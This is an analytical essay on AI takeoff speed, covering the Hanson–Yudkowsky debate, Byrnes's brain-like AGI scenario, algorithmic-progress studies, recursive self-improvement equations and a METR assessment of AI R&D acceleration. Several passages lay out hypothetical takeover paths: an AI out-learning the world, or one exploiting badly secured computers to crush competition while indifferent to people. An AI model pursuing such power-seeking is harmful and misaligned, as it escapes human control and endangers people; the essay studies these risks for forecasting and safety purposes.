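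Accounts of these proofs describe a good deal of work at run time. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, near the end, Claude pulled far ahead. The result was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture found its proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. Training may also have contributed. Khatri and colleagues attribute much of the ability of today's models to reason at length to reinforcement learning, and it is reasonable to suppose that it mattered here. This is an inference from how developers generally build such models, and it does not establish how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and the long runs each contributed.

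The proofs therefore refute the claim that systems which begin by imitating people cannot go beyond human knowledge. They do not show that imitation alone would have been enough, and they come from the field where answers are easiest to check. Where nobody can score an answer, models still rely mostly on what people have written, and human knowledge may indeed limit them. That limit would not hold back the dangerous abilities. Christiano's example of an easily measured task is persuading someone, which a system can practise by trial and error, whereas helping the same person work out what is true has no such score.

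## A missing insight as the route to general intelligence

If today's methods reach a limit, AI would need a new idea to get past it, and risk arguments then depend on how much a single idea could improve AI. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson asked how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means the general design of a mind, not its knowledge of particular topics. People could not simply learn such an insight from a book, because only a mind built around it could use it. Hanson left out the advantages that all software has over brains, such as code that can rewrite itself, because every AI team would have them and they could not put one team far ahead of the rest.

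Hanson was summing up a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky held that whoever came first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a far larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. They had argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

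### Chimpanzees, IQ and the invention of science

Yudkowsky's best evidence for large insights was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small improvement in brain design. Hanson credited culture instead. He argued that language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then knowledge accumulates. Latecomers to farming and industry did well, but chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to share the gains. However, chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, so something in the human brain had to make language possible. Hanson's account leaves open how large that change was.

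Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the example in a written exchange. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, and Yudkowsky answered that it never selected people for nuclear engineering either. It selected people for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also design a nuclear plant. So a fairly small number of added genes must be able to make a species competent in many fields at once.

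In the next conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argued about brain size. Christiano thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Yudkowsky objected that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could. He argued that if size were enough, high intelligence should have appeared long ago. Christiano replied that elephants mostly use their brains to run big bodies, and Cotra said that elephants have fewer connections between neurons. Christiano added that brains had been growing faster and faster among primates and birds well before humans appeared.

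That last fact fits either view, since a better design might have made larger brains useful enough to evolve. Which view is right matters for AI. If chimpanzees already had the right design, the last step to humans came from scaling it up. Yudkowsky accepted that intelligence would be less frightening if adding more of the same brought predictable gains.

Yudkowsky also pointed to IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which could mean that a single capacity drives them all. Hanson offered other explanations: clever people tend to have children together, skill at one task helps with another, and some brains may have better chemistry. Hanson's argument is stronger, because everybody in an IQ study has the same basic brain design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a new design could do.

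Another of Yudkowsky's examples was the invention of science, a single method that brought progress in many fields. Hanson answered that science needed enough people communicating with one another, that people had probably tried similar things earlier on too small a scale, and that nobody's brain had to change. The example shows that a general improvement in thinking is possible, but science spread to anyone who cared to learn it, so it did not leave a single group in charge.

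Hanson based his own case on studies finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Veteran AI researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Even Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, had concluded that AI's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Hanson admitted that Lenat's next system, Cyc, held a great deal of hand-entered knowledge but still did not learn fast. Language models later got much further by learning from text.

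### How one project could take over

Hanson set out how Yudkowsky's premise leads to a takeover by one project. In this scenario, AI research reaches a critical level, and one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, even if they share their results, and rebuilds itself around each one. Soon it is so good at thinking in general that it can out-learn the rest of the world. Even if it started out knowing almost nothing, after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined. If the original insight is powerful enough, the AI reaches this level in one jump.

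If progress comes from many small insights, as Hanson assumes, no team's AI gets far ahead of the others. A single insight that made one team's research a hundred times faster would let it outpace fifty equal rivals, even if they pooled everything. But if progress consists of a thousand insights that each add 1%, a team ten insights ahead works only about 10% faster than any one rival, and the others together outpace it. Hanson used the term "lumpy design" for products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and listed it among the factors that let one competitor win by a wide margin. Information leaks have the opposite effect because rivals copy the best design.

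Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse, decades before most people used them. The team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky argued that the team failed because its output did not feed back strongly enough into its own ability. This seems a fair reply, since the tools did not change the researchers' brains. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about a project that could redesign the mind doing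 the research.

### Byrnes's brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He argues for something much closer to Yudkowsky's old picture, in which a small team with little hardware builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that suddenly becomes superintelligent. Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever data, training or scaffolding developers add. He counts a system as AGI only if it could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. The essay mainly explores what would follow if another kind of AI succeeded, and does not argue for his claim about language models.

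Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random settings and learns everything from experience. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. So a learning algorithm that can invent farming, science and rockets certainly exists, but nobody yet knows how it works.

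Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. One brain design, shared by eight billion people, does every job that people do. Somebody who practises operating a new remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without needing a new brain design. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be as adaptable. He thinks that language models lack this core and that developers make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

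Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could both train and run a system with human ability at human speed. He also puts the training compute at about a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, or one-thirtieth of what Chinchilla needed. Byrnes bases the estimate on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and leaves its defence to other writings. A commenter on the essay puts a human lifetime of brain activity at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is fifteen times as much. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford even the higher figure.

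Byrnes's last premise is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a system that seems irrelevant to AGI from ASI. He bases this on how such a system would learn. Language models gain a great deal of human competence early on by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. He gives the example of children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He thinks anything that could stop a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing intellectual work that language models can't, so its developers would have overcome those obstacles before it impressed anyone.

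### A sudden takeoff without self-improvement

To explain the speed of his scenario, Byrnes borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, assumes that recalcitrance is high and rising. Progress still speeds up because AI systems take over the research, and optimization power grows even faster than recalcitrance. In Byrnes's scenario, optimization power can stay constant because recalcitrance is low all the way from the first impressive result to ASI.

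The 30 person-years of research in Byrnes's scenario would take a team of fifteen people two years. *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years for a similar gain, and the same team would need more than 60,000 years to supply just one million. Only the *AI 2027* scenario therefore requires AIs to do the research.

Byrnes estimates that AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to ASI in somewhere between zero and two years. Training might take a couple of weeks, and he does not rule out a single training run passing both AGI and ASI. He agrees that an AI could then improve itself, but thinks this would only shorten the end of an already short period. Yudkowsky stressed AI's skill at AI research, whereas Byrnes thinks an AI with that skill would already have the general competence that makes it dangerous.

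In this scenario, superintelligence probably appears before its makers have finished testing it, in a world much like today's. The public gets almost no warning because, contrary to Christiano's expectation, weaker versions don't transform the economy first. The new system also finds many unused opportunities, such as badly secured computers and profitable businesses that nobody has started. Byrnes thinks one system could therefore gain enough power to crush all competition. He expects it to be indifferent to people unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough in alignment, and he sees little time for AI to help with that work. Once the method is known, he adds, tens of thousands of actors could train such a system, far too many for rules aimed at large data centres to control.

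### Why nobody has found it yet

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found an idea worth so much money. Byrnes associates it with Christiano, who in the 2021 conversations contrasted innovations with industries. An innovation can leap ahead, but it usually has little effect at first. By the time it matters, many people are working on it, and progress becomes steadier. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered. Christiano expected AI to develop as computers, cars and solar panels did, and considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible case.

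Yudkowsky thought that a technology could have nearly all of its parts and still have almost no effect. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 times it grows. Similarly, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95% of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

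Christiano and colleagues applied the same disagreement to AI that improves itself. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI would take to "foom" without human help. He expected this time to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year, so a system that needs two years would come well before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about how much time would separate them. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time to drop from infinite to finite at some point. Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long.

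The debate included a real case, the game of Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. His best guess was that AlphaZero then came about ten years ahead of the trend, which he attributed to how little had previously been invested in Go. So even on Christiano's view, large jumps can happen in neglected areas, and the question is whether brain-like AI is neglected. Language models attract most of the money, which supports Byrnes's case. But Byrnes himself mentions that decades of work and billions of dollars have gone into understanding the cortex, and LeCun's company has over $1 billion for its own alternative.

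Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs in profitable fields rarely come many years late. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new baseball bat shape from 2025. These are weak comparisons, because no large group of well-paid experts was looking for them. His stronger example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Confusion in that field lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

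Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger objection in a comment on the essay. He argues that people will have weaker, less efficient versions of the method before anyone has the complete one, and that they will combine these with language models and run them in the largest data centres. If an early version needs a thousand times as much compute as a brain, big developers will reach human level first. Greenblatt expects them to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates from the training records of a related program that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

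Byrnes answers that something would have to hold the new method back for years while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't see what that would be. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in 100,000 existing papers on the brain. Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency, which is plausible because the first versions of most software run badly. His objection mainly weakens the claims about cheap hardware and small teams. A new idea could still change AI within a year or two, but one of today's largest AI companies would probably control it.

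### How simple is the brain's algorithm?

The genome limits how complicated a brain's design can be, but one commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that it still has ample room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation should have been useful when it appeared. An AI team with only half of them might therefore have an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take many more years.

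Another commenter points out that copying a machine is different from developing one gradually. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes adds that half-finished brain-like systems would be worse than language models, so few people would notice them.

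Even a simple core might take a long time to put to use. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting them to their present level took years of research. The genome argument puts a limit on the length of the recipe, but it is much weaker evidence about how long people will need to find the recipe or make it work well.

It is also possible that the cortex holds no important insight that AI designs still lack. Another commenter observes that several recent network designs match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without clearly beating it. These designs may all share the important ingredients, with scale supplying most of the rest, or they may all share the same defect. The cortex shows that general intelligence is possible with brain-like hardware and a human childhood, but this doesn't rule out existing designs reaching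 it by another path.

### Language models as the discoverers

Language models might themselves find the missing insight. Byrnes disagreed in 2025, grouping them with search engines and programming software as helpful tools that would never work as independent researchers. That prediction looks much less safe now. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time, and Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

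No computer can certify in advance that a new learning algorithm will scale, the way it can check a proof. But if Byrnes is right that general intelligence needs little compute, researchers could test each candidate by training a small system and measuring what it learns. Language models do best at this kind of search, where they can try many ideas and score the results automatically. His low estimate of compute therefore makes it more likely that language models will find the algorithm first.

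Byrnes's second answer is that it hardly matters who finds the new method, because the worst danger begins afterwards. This answer is more convincing, since a human discoverer would not make the resulting system any safer. However, who finds the method does affect who gets the system. The firms with the strongest language models would probably make the discovery, and they would already be using AI to speed up their research.

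### What the transformer shows about large insights

The transformer is the best recent example of an architectural insight. Google researchers published it in 2017, and it replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much the transformer and other ideas contributed to that gain.

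They first took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Next they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the transformer's advantage changed with scale. They expressed the advantage as a factor f, meaning that an LSTM needs f times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same result.

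| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the unavoidable minimum | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 above the minimum | 29 times |
| Typical training compute of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Typical training compute of 2023 (extrapolated, for a transformer without later refinements) | 352 times |

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, while its later refinements helped about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers made up 72% of that gain, or 88% when combined with the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data.

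The larger figures depend on a long extrapolation, because Chinchilla had over two thousand times as many parameters as the biggest model in these experiments. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else after 2023. Still, the advantage over LSTMs more than tripled within the small range the experiments covered.

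A single idea accounts for most of the measured progress, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's expectation of many small innovations. But as Hanson expected, the idea did not put one project far ahead of the others. Google published it, rivals copied it, and only those who could afford huge training runs got its full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues warn that in small experiments a transformative method may look only modestly better than the old one, or even worse. A researcher with one graphics card could therefore discover such a method and discard it.

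DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, fits the same pattern. Its final training run took less than a tenth of the chip-hours of a comparable Meta model, and on weaker chips, but Epoch AI notes that the model's most important innovations work best at large scale. If the next big insight resembles these, someone working in a basement with little hardware is unlikely to find it. Byrnes would reply that curves for language models don't apply to a brain-like system because it learns differently. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives this some support, as it treats scale dependence as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

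In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes draws on these findings to estimate that, apart from the transformer itself and the right settings for it, the core learning algorithm has become only about ten times more efficient since 2018. He attributes much of what people call algorithmic progress to better data or software tuned to particular chips. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program that matches it for $73. He divides this 600-fold saving into factors of roughly 8 for data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms and 2.5 for tuning.

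He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do. If that is also true of the next approach, it will improve very fast once it works at all, without a long series of refinements to slow it down. He calls the evidence not terribly strong, and other measurements suggest a different conclusion. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. This figure includes the later stages of training and describes followers catching up, so it doesn't directly contradict an estimate for the core algorithm. But it suggests that a lot of improvement can remain after the central idea is in place.

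The transformer's history is also a problem for Byrnes's argument. Developers took about five years to get from the first transformer models to GPT-4, and they did not correct the balance between model size and data until 2022, partly because the experiments were expensive. Byrnes expects no such delay with brain-like AI because he thinks experiments on it would be cheap. His case for a sudden takeoff therefore depends heavily on his estimate of how much compute such AI would need, the premise he defends least in the essay.

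### Alarm and reassurance from the same premise

Several leading researchers agree that AI needs a new idea, though few of them share Byrnes's conclusions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He thought models generalise far worse than people do, and expected systems that learn as well as humans within 5 to 20 years. Byrnes's range for the next approach is nearly the same, "probably 5 to 25 years". Sutskever takes the danger seriously and sees the power of such systems as the central problem. But he has come to favour releasing them gradually so that the world can adjust, which assumes there will be intermediate versions to release.

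Two months earlier, Sutton told Patel that language models lack goals and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. He wants agents that learn continually from experience. He also considers it inevitable that AI or enhanced humans will eventually succeed present-day humanity, and thinks people should view this positively. His forecast is about as dramatic as Byrnes's, and they disagree mostly about whether the outcome would be bad.

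LeCun draws the most reassuring conclusion. He has long dismissed fears of extinction, partly because he expects machines to reach the level of a rat or a cat well before that of a person, and partly because he thinks designers can build in goals and guardrails. If progress comes in such steps, engineers will have time to learn from weak systems. Byrnes replies that a new approach gets little attention until it can do things language models can't, and by then it may be almost finished. He considers research into replacing language models the most dangerous of all, and worries that by describing this work as more controllable or robust, researchers win support from people who want to slow AI down.

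One commenter on Byrnes's essay found the premise comforting because, if language models stall, there is no particular reason to expect a better method within ten years, given how long neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm. Another replied that a training run with as much compute as a human lifetime had only recently become affordable, and that its price should fall from $200,000 to about $30,000 in five years, allowing many more people to try out ideas at that scale. That commenter still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress with language models stalls.

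## AI that improves AI as the route to general intelligence

The time it takes to find a missing idea depends on how many researchers are looking for it and how quickly they work. AI systems that can do research increase both, and their discoveries may make their successors even better at research. If this recursive self-improvement compresses years of progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion.

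### Three loops that share a name

In the oldest version, a single program, which Yudkowsky called a "seed AI", rewrites itself. It reads its own source code, finds an improvement, installs it and repeats the process, now slightly better at programming. This could happen on one computer within hours, without anyone noticing. Language models don't match this description well, because their abilities come from billions of learned numbers that nobody knows how to edit by hand, and a large improvement usually takes more training.

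In a laboratory loop, AI does research and development (R&D) that people used to do. Models write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, and the company uses the results to train their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this kind of loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use "software" to mean data, algorithms, code and working methods, all of which a company can improve using the chips it already has.

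In an industrial loop, AI would also improve chip designs and factories, and eventually the robots that build them. This loop could go further than the others because its supply of compute grows, but each round takes years of construction and involves many firms and countries.

Evidence that one of these loops exists is weak evidence of how strong it is or whether the others exist. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That is a laboratory loop, but a 1% saving does little to help the next system find another.

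The laboratory loop has since become much stronger. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and is the work these companies know best. A route to AGI through the loop requires AI research to be automated before most other work. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

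### From Good's argument to Bostrom's formula

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its makers could, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The intelligence explosion doesn't follow without a further premise about the size of the gains. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, the total stays below twice the first gain, however many generations there are.

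Yudkowsky took up this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much additional intelligence an AI gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself, and thought evidence from evolution, economics and computing could help answer this. For example, chip engineers had doubled computing power about every two years, though their own brains never got faster. If those engineers had been running on their own chips, the first doubling would have taken two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. This can't be literally right, because factories and experiments would not speed up along with the engineers. But Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that researchers who thought a million times faster would still need the same number of months to develop their next chip.

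The formula that Byrnes borrowed, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom added a crossover point, after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so optimization power rises with intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than that if recalcitrance falls. The formula clarifies what people disagree about, but neither quantity has a unit, so almost any history of progress can be made to fit it. Economists who study innovation have a version whose quantities researchers can at least try to measure.

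### A growth equation for the loop

Let A be the level of software, measured for example by how little compute a given ability requires. Let E be the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation for how A changes over time:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimization power and A^(β−1) the recalcitrance. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β.

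Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Better software therefore speeds up growth if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, and when r is below 1 it fades. Another way to read r is as the number of times software can double for each doubling of research labour without a change of pace.

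In the simple case where β = 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). The table applies this to a 100,000-fold improvement in software. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure as an estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Growth rate after a 100,000-fold gain, compared with the start | Time the gain takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One tenth | About 23 years |
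| 1.0 | The same | 6.2 years |
| 1.2 | 10 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | 100 times | 1.5 years |

The paths hardly differ at first. After one year, software is about eight times better if r = 1.2 and about five times better if r = 0.8, a difference that an imprecise benchmark could easily hide. It might therefore be hard to tell an intelligence explosion from a fading loop until the explosion was well under way.

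For any r above 1, the equation also gives infinite progress in finite time, after 35 months when r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually. The amount software improves before then matters more for risk than the equation's infinite result, but it is unknown.

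### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which the loop fades.

Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, software has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times faster, which takes about 17 months. The calculation starts from today's speed, so it leaves out the sudden increase in labour that automation would also bring. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a day of a human researcher's work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens. That output is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either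 direction.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that ten times as many researchers make 25 times as much progress, when one would expect them to get in each other's way. Whitfill and Wu do not allow λ above 1 in their version of the equation. The ratio of λ to β may still be right, since a fit with a lower λ would probably give a lower β too. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

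Estimates of r have other problems. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Compute also grew rapidly during the period they studied. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have depended on that growth, particularly if algorithms such as the transformer help mainly at scale, and r would then be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Nobody has a good way to convert a more capable model into a number of researchers, either, since a million mediocre scientists may be unable to replace one exceptional scientist.

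### Whether compute would stop the loop

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If a laboratory had a million brilliant automated researchers but the same data centre as before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied how far research labour can substitute for compute, measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

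One study used 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the firms bought far more compute per employee, as expected if compute can easily replace researchers. The study estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, at 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because an experiment may have to be nearly as large as a firm's best model to teach the firm something about that model. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and more efficient algorithms don't help because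 they reduce the compute needed for the frontier model and the experiments in the same proportion.

If σ is above 1, the loop leads to an explosion under the familiar condition that r is above 1, but if σ is below 1, it does so only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

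The data are too limited to determine which version is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". Their more useful contribution is to isolate the question of how small an experiment can be and still predict what works at full size. If AI systems learn to extrapolate from much smaller experiments than people can, the same data centre can support more research.

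### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim about growth that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A process with many parts can go no faster than the part that improves least. Energy and materials are limited. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it, since exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess.

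He also argues that earlier defences assume what they need to prove. Chalmers's version, for instance, assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is close to assuming that r is at least 1.

Thorstad's best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, which makes r in the growth equation about 5. So ideas can become much harder to find and still come fast enough for a loop to accelerate. The measure of effort includes spending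 on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower, but the example supports Thorstad's opponents more than Thorstad.

A partial answer to the objection that intelligence rises slowly with resources is that an automated workforce can grow without its members becoming more intelligent, because better software makes it possible to run more copies of them. Such a loop might produce a lot of research of ordinary quality without reaching superintelligence.

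Chan and colleagues concede that physical limits would eventually stop the loop of AI improving AI, but this does little to weaken their argument, because a thousandfold improvement before then could still happen too fast for any government to keep up. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has held up best. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that automating software and hardware together, if done fast enough, could overcome tasks that resist automation, but they have no data on which tasks those will be. Training runs are another possible limit, since they can take three months or more.

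### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026 there was evidence from inside a laboratory. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator sent a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny gives these speed-ups, relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

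| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same method with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, and most alternative choices and assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later speed-up. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could mistake the acceleration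 for a single jump. Anthropic's recent unreleased models make that interpretation less likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess is much less secure than the speed-up itself. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

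Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR takes no payment from AI companies and had sole control over its conclusions, but its team was not unanimous. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, the part that would matter most for r and σ.

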